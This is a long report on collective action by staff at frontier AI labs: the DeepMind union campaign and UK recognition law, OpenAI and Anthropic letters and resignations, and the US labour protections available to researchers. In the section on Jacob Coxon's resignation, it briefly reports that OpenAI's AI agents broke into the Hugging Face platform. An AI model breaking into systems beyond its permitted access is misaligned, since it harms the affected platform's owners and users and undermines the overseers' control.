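Steinhorn says the organizers hope for a turnout above 50 percent anyway. A union that won on a turnout of 20 percent would have the same legal rights as one that won on a higher turnout, but managers would have less reason to fear it. A union that loses normally has to wait three years before applying again for the same group of workers.

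Most applications pass the first test, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). Employers can argue that two unions applying together won't cooperate, a question on the committee's *CAC Part 1 Employer Response* (2026). That would be hard to argue here because the CWU and Unite have campaigned together at Google for about two years.

The bargaining unit could cause more trouble. The CAC has to consider whether a proposed unit is compatible with effective management, so Google might object to separating product staff from the researchers they work with. The CWU's tech branch had a similar dispute over the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The two sides disagreed about whether to include managers, and the CAC scheduled a hearing for October 29, with a ruling due by November 20, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining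 unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

Two earlier cases, both started under the old rules, suggest roughly how long a decision could take. Unite won recognition at Surface Transforms, a manufacturer in Liverpool, just over six months after applying, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). At an Apple store in Cambridge, the CWU waited more than a year before the committee declared in June 2026 that the union wasn't entitled to recognition. At those speeds, DeepMind staff would get a final answer between May and late November 2027.

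### The new right of access

Since October 30, 2026, British unions have also had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit. An employer that keeps refusing can be fined up to £500,000, according to Stan. The CAC handles disputes over access as well, and appointed 23 new members in July to help with the new law, according to *CAC Expanded to Support Employment Rights Act Changes* (2026).

Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other specialists, was the first to use this right at Google. Under an agreement announced on November 2, it can speak to Google's British staff in person and online, and run sessions at offices such as King's Cross in London. Google said it made the agreement to comply with the new law while preserving "direct dialogue" with staff (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

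Access lets a union recruit at Google but doesn't require Google to bargain with that union. Prospect hopes to sign up enough members to seek recognition in its own right, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work. Prospect's arrival could help the DeepMind campaign by making union membership seem more normal. It could also draw away people who want better pay but don't want their union to campaign against military contracts.

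### Pay, hours and holidays

A Google spokesperson said the company had turned down a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). Employees told Steinhorn that management now argues a union could negotiate only over such matters, not over which contracts or technologies staff work on.

Management is right that the law can't force it to bargain over military work. When the CAC imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions know this, and Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, part of the wider campaign, asks for bargaining on exactly those subjects.

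The union is unlikely to win a say over military work by arguing that "pay, hours and holidays" covers it. In 2001 the CAC decided that "pay" included an employer's pension contributions, but Parliament later excluded pensions from the definition. That extension seems modest, and the choice of military customers is much further from the ordinary meaning of pay.

Recognition would bring a few other rights. Unite tells Google staff that a recognized union can consult the company about redundancies, health and safety, and transfers of staff to another employer. The union could also appoint safety representatives, though their powers mainly concern dangers to employees.

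Even on pay, the law only requires Google to take part in the bargaining procedure. The CAC can't order a raise if the talks fail.

The employer and the union can agree to add any subject. All four of the campaign's demands depend on such an agreement, though the right to refuse work is partly connected to pay.

| Demand | Can the law make Google bargain over it? | What Google could agree to |
|---|---|---|
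| End military uses | No | Decline new contracts and let current ones expire |
| Restore the weapons pledge | No | Put the pledge in an agreement with the union |
| Independent ethics body | No | Show proposed contracts to a body with staff members before signing |
| Right to refuse work | Probably not, but the union could bargain over the pay of people who change projects | Add the right to each employee's contract |

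### What a voluntary agreement would be worth

British law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer isn't legally enforceable unless the two sides state in writing that it is. If Google restored the weapons pledge in an agreement without that statement, the unions couldn't go to court to stop Google from dropping it again, though Google would face a public fight with them.

The right to refuse is different because it can become part of each employee's contract. An employee disciplined for refusing military work could then go to court alone, whatever the status of the union agreement. Of the four demands, this seems the easiest for Google to accept and for employees to enforce.

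The right to refuse would also do the least to stop military work, because Google could give the work to someone else. Much of what DeepMind builds is also general-purpose. If a researcher makes Gemini better at reading satellite images so that it can forecast harvests, the Pentagon may get the same improvement. That researcher could not refuse the work if the right covered only projects with a military label, which is the version Google would presumably insist on. But extending the right to anything the military might use would let most people working on Gemini refuse most of their work.

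An ethics body would come too late for the current Pentagon contract. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind scientist, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Google had acknowledged it "can't veto usage" under the deal. The body could still examine renewals and new deals if Google let it see them before signing. The British staff would also need Google's leaders in California to agree, since managers in London probably lack the authority to refuse Pentagon contracts.

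### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, who supports the campaign, won a concession from Google without bargaining rights. She joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. When she took the job, she knew nothing about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. She learned more about it on maternity leave, and after returning in August 2025 she urged her team to act.

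Liguori told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She began posting news articles in internal channels instead. She said the company deleted links containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language". She stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20, 2026. In her resignation letter, she also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea", according to Biddle.

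Liguori then made public a non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that forbids staff to criticize the company for life. She told Steinhorn she had found no clause as restrictive at any other frontier lab. Her departure and that of another researcher in October prompted British colleagues to check their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees discussed the clause in an internal group, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*, according to a Washington Post report summarized in InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026).

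Google answered that it didn't apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Existing contracts didn't change. In early November an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the restriction against people who criticized the company after leaving. By December, Steinhorn reported, Google was considering amending the old contracts too.

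The amendment would matter more than the executive's promise. A new executive could change the policy, and someone deciding whether to criticize one of the world's richest companies may not want to rely on a message to staff. Neither would give current employees much freedom, because the promise covers only former employees.

The clause probably could never have stopped every warning. Under British law, a contract can't prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to anyone's health or safety. But a disclosure has to contain information, and the conditions for going to the press are stricter than those for telling the employer or a regulator. A researcher with evidence that a model had failed a safety test might be protected, while one who simply thought the Pentagon deal was immoral probably wouldn't be.

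### The case against the union

DeepMind says it respects employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union, has listened to both supporters and opponents, and has acted in good faith. Google says that it is proud to support national security alongside other leading companies, and that it remains committed to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Managers prefer to deal with employees directly, which has some value at a company where a researcher can message the chief executive, but Turner's experience is evidence against relying on it. He sent a proposal about the Pentagon deal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that it then "wilt[ed] unattended" until Google signed. A recognized union with an agreed right to discuss such deals couldn't have made Google accept the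 proposal, but it could at least have demanded an answer.

Management could also argue on democratic grounds that elected governments decide how their armed forces fight, and that it isn't obvious that 1,200 well-paid people in London should be able to overrule them. Supporters can reply that they want to decide only what they and their employer build, and that the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. That reply supports the individual right to refuse more strongly than the demand to end all military use.

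DeepMind says some staff oppose the union, but there is almost no other public record of them. Their doubts may include those Unite addresses in its questions and answers for Google employees, such as whether everyone in the same role would get the same pay, whether staff could still take problems straight to their manager, and whether bargaining over pay, hours and holidays is too limited to be worthwhile. A researcher who has negotiated a large pay package alone might see little to gain. Others may support the military work. If the union wins, it will also bargain on behalf of the staff who oppose it.

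### What might persuade Google

The organizers' best argument is that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. Employees told Steinhorn that managers worry about people leaving and that the lab hasn't had layoffs in years. These employees have a reason to make the claim, and the Worker Agency, an advocacy firm, publishes Steinhorn's newsletter. But the claim is plausible because labs compete for researchers. Some employees want to organize now, before automation makes them easier to replace.

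A strong ballot result would show Google how many people want a union. It would reveal less about their views on military work, because some would vote yes for better pay. The unions could ask members separately whether they would strike or leave over the Pentagon contract, though a low number would weaken the unions' position.

The CWU has raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. British unions can call a strike even if the employer doesn't recognise them, but they need to ballot their members first. The law protects the strike only if it mainly concerns matters such as working conditions or job duties. Employees who stopped working on Gemini without a lawful ballot could lose their jobs.

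A 1977 case suggests how the unions might frame their demand. To protest against apartheid, a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a dispute about employment and blocked the action. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the court might have decided differently if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. But in 1982 a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, warned that unions can't turn an unrelated dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding a contract term.

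A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon deal would therefore be legally risky. A strike for an individual right to refuse military work would have a better chance of legal protection, because it concerns what employees must do in their own jobs. Granting that right would also be a much smaller concession for Google than giving up the contract. The company gave way on the lifetime clause when keeping it brought bad publicity and little benefit, and it might come to see resisting a narrow right to refuse in the same way.

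## What have the staff of frontier labs achieved by acting together?

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have no union but have acted together, mostly through joint letters, disclosures to reporters and public resignations. They have changed who runs OpenAI and what its former employees may say about it. It is harder to show that they have changed how a lab trains or tests its models.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

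On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, employees wrote to the board that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman as a member of the board.

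Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. No other action by lab staff has had such a clear effect. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so the threat to leave was believable, and the signers would have given up relatively little by leaving. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, but OpenAI had little choice once nine-tenths of its staff threatened to leave.

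Some employees may have signed for reasons other than loyalty to Altman. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that some staff were afraid to cross Altman and that staff had been told the company would collapse without him.

OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit that was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors', so the staff had overruled the body responsible for overseeing the company. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had not removed Altman over product safety. Even so, the episode showed future directors what could happen if they dismissed a popular chief executive. The staff gained no lasting rights, such as a say in choosing new directors.

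### OpenAI's exit agreements

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the following months. One of them, Jan Leike, had helped lead the team working on how to control future AI systems. He wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Others said almost nothing about why they left.

That month Vox reporter Kelsey Piper uncovered one likely reason. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign what she called an "extremely restrictive" agreement, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. It contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, and they couldn't reveal that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

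Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign. He believed this would cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to discuss the terms. Other former employees gave documents to Vox.

Within about a week of the disclosures, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, though Vox reported that he had signed corporate documents that allowed it. The timing leaves little doubt that the disclosures caused the change. The disclosures involved a few people and one reporter, far fewer than the 700 who had signed the letter to the board.

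The change left OpenAI's ordinary confidentiality rules in place. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it wouldn't enforce its past non-disparagement agreements against people who raised safety concerns, but Google DeepMind staff in London were still discovering a lifetime clause in their contracts in October 2026.

### A right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of AI, The Spokesman-Review reported. They wrote that companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. *Ex-OpenAI staff call for "right to warn" about AI risks without retaliation* reports that some signers of the letter, titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", stayed anonymous for fear of repercussions. Every signer still working at OpenAI withheld their name.

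They asked AI companies to:

- stop using or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- let employees discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

*The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a research center at Northwestern University, criticized the signers for dwelling on legal agreements instead of the dangers. The public did need to hear about the dangers, but people who could lose their savings by describing them had good reason to deal with the agreements first.

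OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline. No frontier developer appears to have adopted all four principles. California's SB 53 later required large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, which resembles part of the second principle. The letter may have helped, but legislators had also heard from many other supporters of whistleblower protection.

Former employees also tried to keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control. In April 2025, 12 of them, including the safety researcher Steven Adler, filed a brief arguing for this in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, as Adler discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. The following month OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it credited talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had legal power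 over the restructuring, so they probably mattered more than the brief.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint statement by lab staff was *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), in which 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing such work across the industry. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

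The signers wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Company leaders also signed the statement, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. A junior researcher took little risk by signing something the boss had signed. The number of signatures therefore shows how widely people shared the concern, but it is little evidence of how many would defy their employers.

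The signers also directed their request at the government and did not threaten any action if it refused. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI replied that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The accord that the companies signed with President Trump two months later dealt with their internal controls, audits and boards, not with an international system for slowing research.

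The statement's most likely effect was to make a slowdown easier to discuss. A researcher at one lab could now see that senior people at rival labs shared the worry. Companies would need that knowledge to agree on a slowdown, because each would have to believe that the others might go along.

### OpenAI's politics

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI staff said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

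OpenAI's spokesperson said that internal debate was good, but that the company's policy positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had concluded, after a political backlash and several safety incidents, that some regulation was inevitable, and wanted to shape the rules in their favor. Both explanations fit the public record, as does staff pressure. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI's executives were planning before the staff objected.

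A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates. The complaint is some evidence that the researchers had influence, since the source had no obvious reason to flatter them. But a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give a further $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers publicly attacked the group. The donation was personal, so he could change his mind without changing the company's plans. The timing suggests that the researchers helped persuade him, though other public criticism of the group could also have done so.

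On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi presented the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent, though the company's stated reason was how the employees had handled information, not their opinions. Labs do have to protect their secrets, but employees often need internal information to show that a danger is real, so the firings could also discourage people who have something important to report.

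### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. The post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important staff members still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning.

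Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. In January 2025 Adler disclosed that he had left OpenAI and called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he hadn't been its head of safety, according to CNN (2026).

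Coxon's account was more specific than Sharma's, but timing seems to have mattered more to the attention it received. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and an AI had recently solved a famous mathematical problem. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had since dried out. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, admits thinking little of the resignation at first, and links its later prominence to the Hugging Face breach. The next researcher to quit can't count on as much attention.

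Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by chief executives who were also calling for a slowdown. Coxon's post can't have started all of this, because Newton notes that OpenAI had published a series of blog posts expressing worry the weekend before. There also appears to be no public evidence that Anthropic changed its training plans because Coxon left.

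The endorsements from colleagues showed that employees who weren't leaving shared the worry. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

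OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The report is good evidence that staff were afraid, though it gives no number beyond "many" and the employees had not made a joint demand. If labs keep their strongest models to themselves, outsiders will depend even more on employees to learn what those models can do.

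### Why companies listen to researchers

Much of the staff's power comes from how few people know how to improve the largest models. Labs compete for these people and have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. If a company believes this, researchers can influence it without making a formal threat.

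Workers with scarce skills can win promises that a company later breaks. Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders turned down an offer from Facebook in 2014 that would have paid them twice as much as Google's. Google had agreed to keep their technology away from militaries and to let an independent ethics board govern any human-level AI. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay for them and their staff, and they stayed. They had as much bargaining power as anyone in the field, but no outside body to enforce the deal.

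Employees may also see a model fail a test months before the public hears of the model, and they can tell whether the company follows its written safety policy. But they may risk their jobs or a lawsuit if they reveal the details. It is safer for them to give a vague warning, though the company can dismiss it more easily.

Researchers are also more believable than their employers when they warn of danger. Newton observes that people can reasonably suspect AI companies of using such warnings as marketing or to win favorable regulation. Coxon was harder to suspect because he had given up his job and had worked on making models more capable rather than on criticizing them.

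These advantages belong mostly to an elite. A contractor who rates model answers may know about a serious flaw but lacks the thousands of online followers that a famous scientist has.

### Should worried staff quit?

The success of Coxon's post intensified an old argument about whether people who fear their employer's technology should keep building it. In October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told lab employees who prioritize safety to leave. He acknowledged that labs have far more information and resources than anyone outside, which is a good reason to stay. But he argued that the labs' safety work wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*).

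Bengio quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen, kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio has an interest in persuading them to leave, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire such people to build safer AI. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

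The writer Scott Alexander took the other side in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for the view that careful companies should stop even if their rivals won't, and that worried employees should quit whatever their role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes the argument roughly as follows:

1. A global pause in AI development would be the best outcome, and people should work for it.
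2. The pause probably won't happen, so much of the hope for a good outcome lies in how companies behave without one.
3. In that case, it would help to have companies full of people who take the danger seriously.
4. If those people quit, they give up that chance in order to make a pause slightly more likely, and they might not even achieve that.

Mowshowitz considers the second step Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks public resignations clearly raise the alarm, and that a moderate number would probably help whether or not a pause happens. Coxon's resignation supports his view that they raise the alarm. It also prompted colleagues to speak up, so one person's resignation can make it easier for others to object from inside the company.

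In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes the plan for what to do if AI development isn't paused. Under that plan, the careful companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they could, then use their lead over less careful rivals to make it safer. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, because in both, people who believe they are the good guys speed up so that the bad guys don't get there first. Scott Alexander could reply that some developers really are more careful than others, but each lab has a strong incentive to believe that it is one of the careful ones.

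The evidence on whether staff can influence a lab by staying comes mostly from people defending their own choice to stay or leave. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that departed staff said leaders listened carefully and promised changes but didn't act. The people who spoke to Curi about influencing OpenAI's policies include current employees. Neither group is a fair sample, because staff who felt they had influence were more likely to stay.

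Leaving can also weaken the colleagues who remain. If 15 of the 30 worried researchers on a team of 100 quit, and the lab replaces them with people who aren't worried, the worried share of the team falls from 30 to 15 percent. A commenter in the forum discussion *Unions for AI safety?* adds that hiring managers may screen out safety-minded applicants if they come to see such people as likely to cause trouble. In another discussion, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a commenter doubts that workers will necessarily care about safety as much as management does.

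Whether someone should quit should depend more on their job than SURA allows. Someone who makes models more capable speeds up the race by staying, so they need a lot of influence over the company to make up for it. Someone who tests models for dangerous behavior may be the only person likely to notice a particular problem. The case for quitting therefore seems stronger for people like Coxon than for testers.

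One of the interviewed researchers said their plan was to not take part, quit and tell people, and that they had no idea what to do after that. Alexander similarly complains that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a more definite step that staff could ask for. A lab would stop its work on more capable models and move the people doing it to safety and product work, so nobody would lose their job. It would resume if its example didn't persuade others to pause. Alexander had suggested that a company would find it easier to promise to pause if others did than to pause alone. Irving disagrees, because a company can define its own pause around its own teams, whereas a conditional promise requires it to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped.

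### Threatening to leave together

Employees who threaten to quit keep their influence until they have to carry out the threat, and one who resigns alone gives it up. Employees could therefore agree in advance to resign together if the company takes a specified action, such as releasing a model that has failed a required safety test.

Suppose that 200 researchers would sign such a pledge if they knew that at least 100 colleagues had too. An open list may stay empty because nobody wants to sign first. If a trusted outsider collected the names in secret and published them only once 100 people had signed, all 200 could sign safely. OpenAI's staff managed without this arrangement in 2023 because they felt strongly and Microsoft was offering them jobs.

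The expected cost of a pledge to resign seems low when people sign it. If a researcher would lose $3 million in unvested shares by leaving, and there is a 5 percent chance of having to leave, the expected cost is $150,000. But once the company crosses the line, keeping the pledge would cost that researcher the full $3 million. Researchers on work visas could also lose the right to live in the country. Some signers will look for an excuse to stay, and executives know this, so they may not believe the threat.

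The pledge would be hard to word. If it covers only a test that the company designs, the company can make the test easier. If it covers any "reckless" release, the signers may disagree about whether one has happened. The 2023 letter avoided this problem because everyone could see whether Altman had returned.

### If AI does the research

Labs are trying to automate the work that makes their researchers hard to replace. Lovely argues that researchers who succeed in this will lose their leverage first, and that everyone else will lose theirs afterwards. The organizers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine say in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) that AI has already weakened tech workers more broadly.

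OpenAI has published figures that help to test this. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. How this affects staff leverage depends on whether the agents can carry on without the people who direct them. Suppose half the researchers walk out, and an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's.

| Agent-workdays per human workday | Effort lost if the agents carry on | Effort lost if their agents stop too |
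|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.1 (OpenAI, August 2026) | 12% | 50% |
| 20 | 2% | 50% |

OpenAI's situation probably falls between the two columns. The company says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If those people left, the agents could still do a lot of research, but they would have much less guidance on what to work on.

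Automation could therefore make a few people more powerful for a while, even as it weakens most of their colleagues. But the people who set a lab's priorities tend to be senior, and some are the executives the staff want to influence. A company could also ask the remaining researchers to direct their departed colleagues' agents, which would move the company toward the middle column of the table. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

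Employees' knowledge could also become a weaker check on the company. If 500 people see the results of a dangerous test, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent. If only 20 people see them because AI agents do the rest of the work, the chance falls to 18 percent. With fewer people to suspect, the company could also more easily work out who had spoken.

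Researchers who want a say in what labs do after 2028 have reason to bargain for it now. They would need terms that someone else can enforce, such as a contract that provides for arbitration or a law overseen by a regulator. DeepMind's founders relied on Google's promise of an ethics board, and that promise lapsed even though their skills were still scarce.

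## What does US law protect when lab employees organize or speak out?

Suppose twelve researchers at a San Francisco lab conclude that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They refuse to work on it and publish a letter explaining why, and the company fires them all the next day. Two kinds of law might help them. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over working conditions, and whistleblower laws protect people who report certain dangers or violations. Each would protect some of the researchers for some of their actions.

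### Who counts as an employee

The National Labor Relations Act applies whether or not a workplace has a union. That matters at the labs, because Silicon Valley's white-collar workers have mostly stayed out of organized labor, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). The Act covers highly paid professionals but excludes independent contractors, supervisors and managerial employees. Suppose one of the twelve runs a team, another sits on the committee that approves releases, and the other ten do research.

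A supervisor has authority over other employees in at least one of a dozen listed ways, such as hiring, promoting or disciplining them, and exercises it with independent judgment. Recommending these actions counts as authority if executives usually follow the recommendations. If the team leader's views normally decide who gets promoted, firing the leader for signing the letter wouldn't violate the Act. Someone who directs only AI agents presumably isn't a supervisor, because the definition concerns authority over other employees.

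The exclusion of managerial employees comes from the courts. These employees shape an employer's policies and have some discretion in carrying them out. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), a case about buyers who chose suppliers for an aerospace company, the Supreme Court held that the Act excludes all managerial employees, even those who have nothing to do with labor relations. The National Labor Relations Board, which administers the Act, later found that the buyers had too little discretion to count as managerial.

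*NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) is more worrying for a lab's senior staff. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the university's full-time professors were managerial employees because they effectively controlled the curriculum, grading and admissions standards. The Court likened this to deciding what a business produces, on what terms it offers the product and which customers it serves. A lab's release committee makes similar decisions, so the one of the twelve who sits on it might have no protection.

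The other ten are probably covered. The Court wrote in *Yeshiva* that professionals remain covered if their decisions are a routine part of projects their employer has assigned them to, and gave the example of engineers who lead project teams. Knowing the company's technical secrets doesn't exclude them either, because the exclusion for "confidential" employees mainly concerns people who help managers with labor relations.

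If a lab gave its researchers real control over releases, they could become managerial employees and lose their protection under the National Labor Relations Act. Automation might have the same effect if AI agents take over routine research and most of the remaining employees set policy.

### Refusing to work

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for employees' "mutual aid or protection". The leading case on nonunion walkouts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). The furnace that heated a Baltimore machine shop was broken on a January morning when the temperature fell to 11°F. Seven of the eight machinists on the day shift went home, and the company fired them for leaving without the foreman's permission.

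The Court ruled for the machinists. They had no union to speak for them, so they didn't need to make a specific demand before leaving. It didn't matter that the company was already repairing the furnace, because the Act doesn't require a walkout to be wise. A company also can't override the Act with a rule against leaving without permission.

Unlike the lab researchers, the machinists stopped work altogether. If the twelve researchers refuse to work on one model but keep working on other projects, the Board would probably call it a partial strike. It has long held that employees can't take an employer's pay while choosing which of their assigned tasks to do. The researchers would be in a stronger position if they all stopped work completely.

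A company can hire permanent replacements for people who strike over working conditions. It can't fire the strikers, but it may not have to take them back until suitable jobs open up. That wait could be long at a lab that expects AI agents to do more of the work.

Workplace safety law provides a narrower right to refuse work. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects employees who reasonably refuse a task because it puts them in imminent danger of death or serious injury and there isn't time to get help another way. The two workers in that case had refused to walk on a wire screen high above a factory floor after a colleague fell to his death there. The rule wouldn't help researchers who refuse work because they think it endangers the public rather than themselves.

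### Why danger to the public is harder to fit

The letter has to concern the researchers' interests as employees. In the Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), a paper company stopped workers from handing out a union newsletter that criticized a veto of a minimum wage increase and opposed writing a "right-to-work" law into the Texas constitution. The company argued that the Act protected only disputes over things the company could change. The Court disagreed, because employees can also use outside channels to "improve their lot as employees". The Act protected the newsletter even though the company's workers already earned more than the minimum wage.

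Under *Eastex*, lab staff can therefore appeal to legislators, reporters or employees of other companies. But the Court also recognized that the connection to employees' interests can become too weak for the Act to apply. A letter about workers' pay at a rival lab would probably be protected, but one only about the risk of a biological attack might not be.

The Board can be strict about which complaints the Act protects. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses at a nursing home had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The Act had protected machinists who complained that they were too cold, but the Board held that it didn't protect the nurses' call because they were worried about the residents, not about their own working conditions.

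The researchers would have a stronger claim to legal protection if their letter said that 80-hour weeks before the launch were causing them to miss test failures, and that managers had threatened people who reported problems. Hours and discipline are working conditions, even if fixing them would also protect the public. A demand that the company not punish anyone who declines to work on a dangerous model also concerns working conditions. But researchers who have reasonable hours and whose managers don't threaten anyone can't honestly complain about hours or threats, however dangerous the model is.

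Even a letter about working conditions can lose protection if it attacks the employer's product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians in Charlotte, North Carolina. During a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets accusing the station of treating Charlotte as a "second-class city" by showing poor programs. The leaflets didn't mention the dispute, and the Court considered them a disloyal attack on the product. In *Washington Aluminum*, the Court called such activity "indefensible" and distinguished it from the machinists' walkout.

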